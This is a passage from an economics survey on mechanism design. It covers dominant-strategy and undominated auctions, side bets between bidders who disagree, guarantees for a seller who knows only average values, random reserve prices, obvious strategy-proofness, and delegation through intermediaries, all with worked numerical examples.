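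The priors in this example are nearly the same, but the beliefs bidders hold after learning their values differ considerably. A seller with good evidence about those later beliefs might do better. Pham and Yamashita cite work by Ollár and Penta that reaches much more permissive conclusions when those beliefs lie within a suitably small set.

### Mechanisms that are never worse and sometimes better

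A mechanism with the highest guarantee may still be a poor choice. Börgers made this objection in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017), a comment on Chung and Ely. As Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) summarize it in *Undominated Mechanisms*, every dominant-strategy mechanism in Chung and Ely's setting is dominated, meaning that some other mechanism earns at least as much whatever the bidders believe, and more for some beliefs. This is because the seller can profit from side bets between bidders who disagree.

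For example, suppose the seller runs her usual auction with three bidders and also lets bidders 1 and 2 bet on whether bidder 3 will report a high value. The loser pays 10, the winner receives 9 and the seller keeps 1. If bidder 1 thinks the chance is 70% and bidder 2 thinks it is 30%, each expects to gain $0.7\times9-0.3\times10=3.3$, and both accept. Bidder 3 has no stake in the bet, and the other two cannot affect it through their own reports, so honesty in the auction is still best for everyone. If either bidder declines the bet, the seller still earns her usual auction revenue.

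The objection doesn't contradict Chung and Ely's theorem, because adding the betting table doesn't raise the seller's guaranteed revenue. But a seller who cares about anything besides the worst case has a reason to add the table.

Other work extends the theorem beyond auctions of a single good. Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, cover general choices with private values and payoffs linear in money. Besides regularity, they need a condition called the uniform shortest-path tree, which roughly requires that each type's most tempting lie be the same whatever the other parties report. In a regular auction of one good, each type is most tempted to claim the next lower value, whoever the rivals are. In Yao's sale of two goods, by contrast, a buyer who values both goods at 2 would be most tempted to imitate whichever type her rival was. Zhou (2025)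 finds a similar foundation for generalized majority voting between two alternatives when no money changes hands.

Pham and Yamashita report that Yamashita and Zhu (2022) extended Chung and Ely's result to the ex-post standard in an auction with interdependent values but suggested that the result may not hold for interdependent values in general.

### A seller who does not know the distribution

Bachrach and colleagues reverse the assumption about what the seller knows. The values of $n$ bidders are independent draws from one distribution between 0 and 1. The seller can rely on the bidders to share a correct prior, but she knows only one or two averages. For each mechanism that satisfies DSIC and ex-post participation, Bachrach and colleagues find the lowest revenue under any distribution consistent with those averages. They compare the best of these guarantees with the revenue of a Bayesian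 seller who knows the distribution, when it is the worst consistent one for her. No mechanism that bidders may freely decline can guarantee more than this Bayesian revenue. In each of the cases below, the best DSIC guarantee equals it.

The proofs use an equal-revenue distribution, in which a bidder's value is at least $x$ with probability $a/x$ for $x$ between $a$ and 1. A single bidder has value exactly 1 with probability $a$. A seller who posts any price $x$ in this range earns $x\times a/x=a$, so a higher price loses in sales exactly what it gains per sale. Virtual values are therefore zero for every value below 1, and the seller can profit only from bidders whose value is 1. The most she can earn from $n$ bidders is the probability that at least one of them has that value:

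$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

Any second-price auction, with or without a reserve price, earns this much because it always sells to a bidder with value 1 if there is one and gives the lowest type zero surplus.

Suppose the seller knows only that the second-highest value averages $\eta$. In a second-price auction without a reserve, the winner pays the second-highest value, so expected revenue is $\eta$ under every distribution the seller considers possible. Now let $a$ satisfy $1-(1-a)^n=\eta$ (with two bidders and $\eta=0.36$, $a$ is 0.2). The second-price auction earns $\eta$ under the equal-revenue distribution with this $a$, so the second-highest value averages $\eta$, as the seller's information requires. No Bayesian mechanism can earn more than $\eta$ under that distribution, so no mechanism can guarantee the seller more than $\eta$.

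If the seller instead knows that the highest value averages $\mu$, competition may be weak. Suppose there are two bidders and $\mu=0.5$. In the worst case for the plain second-price auction, each bidder has a value of 1 with probability 0.293 and otherwise 0. The auction earns money only if both values are 1, which happens 8.6% of the time. A fixed reserve would help here, but it fails if the values lie just below it. Bachrach and colleagues draw the reserve at random, so that values concentrated at any one level fall below only some of the possible reserves. With their distribution of reserves, the worst case is the equal-revenue distribution with $a\approx0.111$, and the guaranteed expected revenue rises from 0.086 to about 0.21.

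For a seller who knows both averages, the best format depends on the degree of competition. With two bidders and $\mu=0.5$, the plain auction is best if $\eta$ is above 0.21, and knowing $\mu$ then does not improve the guarantee. If $\eta$ is lower, a random reserve is best.

The result for either single average still holds if values may be correlated in any way. Cremer and McLean's bets would give the Bayesian seller a large advantage if the correlation were known, but the worst distributions have no correlation to exploit. If she knows $\eta$, the worst case still has independent values and the guarantee is unchanged. If she knows $\mu$, the worst case has one bidder with an equal-revenue value, and all the others have value 0. The guarantee is then the solution of $a(1-\ln a)=\mu$, which is about 0.187 for $\mu=0.5$. A randomly chosen posted price also achieves this guarantee.

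Mechanisms with equal guarantees can earn different revenue under the distribution the seller faces. If both bidders always value the good at 0.5, a seller who knew this would charge 0.5 and earn 0.5. The auction with the random reserve sells only when the reserve is at or below 0.5, so it earns about 0.32.

Random reserves also fail Börgers, Li and Wang's criterion. If two bidders have the same value $x$, any sale is at price $x$, so the reserve can only prevent a sale. Suppose the reserve is below 0.3 with probability 0.4. When both bidders have value 0.3, the auction earns $0.4\times0.3=0.12$. The seller could instead give each bidder the good with probability 0.4 and earn 0.24, without giving anyone a reason to lie. Börgers and colleagues prove that such a change improves every auction with a truly random reserve. They also prove that no dominant-strategy mechanism dominates a second-price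 auction with a fixed reserve.

### Whether people play their dominant strategies

All these guarantees assume that people play a dominant strategy when they have one. Experimenters have tested this since at least 1980 in second-price auctions and other mechanisms, and participants have often kept playing dominated strategies. Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, stresses that the benefits of dominant-strategy mechanisms depend largely on people understanding that they have a dominant strategy.

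Li's stricter standard, obvious dominance, requires the worst outcome from honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome from a lie, from the point where the two first lead to different actions. Honest bidding in a sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test, because an honest bidder may lose while one who bids too high may win at a price near zero. Bidders have to think through their rivals' possible bids to see that overbidding never helps. Choosing from a menu passes the test, because the agent knows what each contract is worth to her and nobody moves after her. Delegation therefore gives the agent a dominant strategy that is easy to recognize.

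People who care about what others earn are a bigger problem for menus. In ultimatum-game experiments, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or refuse, people often refuse small shares. Suppose a buyer with value 0.55 gets an offer at 0.50, and each dollar of the seller's profit bothers her as much as losing 20 cents. If the good costs the seller nothing, his profit is 0.50, which bothers her as much as losing 0.10. She would gain only 0.05 from buying, so she refuses. If the good costs him 0.40, his profit is only 0.10, and she accepts. Her payoff depends on his cost, so the private-values assumption fails and she has a reason to infer his cost from the offer.

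### What a missing benchmark means for delegation

A principal who deals with everyone directly can choose how much robustness she wants. She can use BIC if she trusts her estimate of the bidders' beliefs, and use DSIC or add a betting table if she doesn't. Under Thereze and Vaidya's theorem, a principal who delegates has no such choice on the agent's side, however confident she is in her estimate.

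For a cautious principal the requirement may cost nothing. In the sale with the signal, she earned 1.5 if she heard from both parties and 1.3 through the intermediary. The 1.5 relied on a buyer with value 1 believing that the signal would be low with probability 0.8. Suppose this buyer thinks that both signals are equally likely, as in Chung and Ely's construction, while a buyer with value 2 has correct beliefs. Let $q_L$ and $q_H$ be the low-value buyer's chances of getting the good after each signal, and $t_L$ and $t_H$ her payments. She takes part only if $t_L+t_H\le q_L+q_H$. After allowing for what the high-value buyer could gain by imitating her, revenue is at most

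$$1+\tfrac12(t_L+t_H)-0.2q_L-0.8q_H\;\le\;1+0.3q_L-0.3q_H\;\le\;1.3.$$

The intermediary's prices of 1 and 2 earn 1.3 whatever the buyer believes. A principal who does not know the buyer's beliefs can therefore guarantee 1.3 with or without an intermediary, and the loss of 0.2 disappears. This argument does not apply to the losses in balanced-budget trade, because Chung and Ely's theorem is about a seller's revenue.

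The intermediary's incentives are still Bayesian, so the principal needs to know what the intermediary believes about the agent. In the trading problem where the seller can ask 2 or 3.50, one who values the good at 0 asks 2 only if he thinks the chance of a buyer with value 4 is below $4/7$. If he is more optimistic, he asks 3.50 and loses the trade with the buyer who values the good at 2. The principal can make the arrangement safer by lowering the higher price towards 3, which raises the threshold to almost $2/3$.

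When types fill an interval, there is no such slack. In the auction where the intermediary names a price $r$ and pays $r/2$ if the agent declines, he names his own value only if he thinks hers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose he believes instead that her value is below $s$ with probability $s^2$. His expected payoff is then $r^2(\theta_1-r/2)$, which is highest at $r=\tfrac43\theta_1$, as long as that is at most 1. With a value of 0.6 he names 0.8, so he gets the good even if the agent values it at 0.7. Charging him $2r/3$ would correct this, but the principal would have to know his beliefs to choose that charge. Under either charge, the agent buys if her value is above the price she sees.
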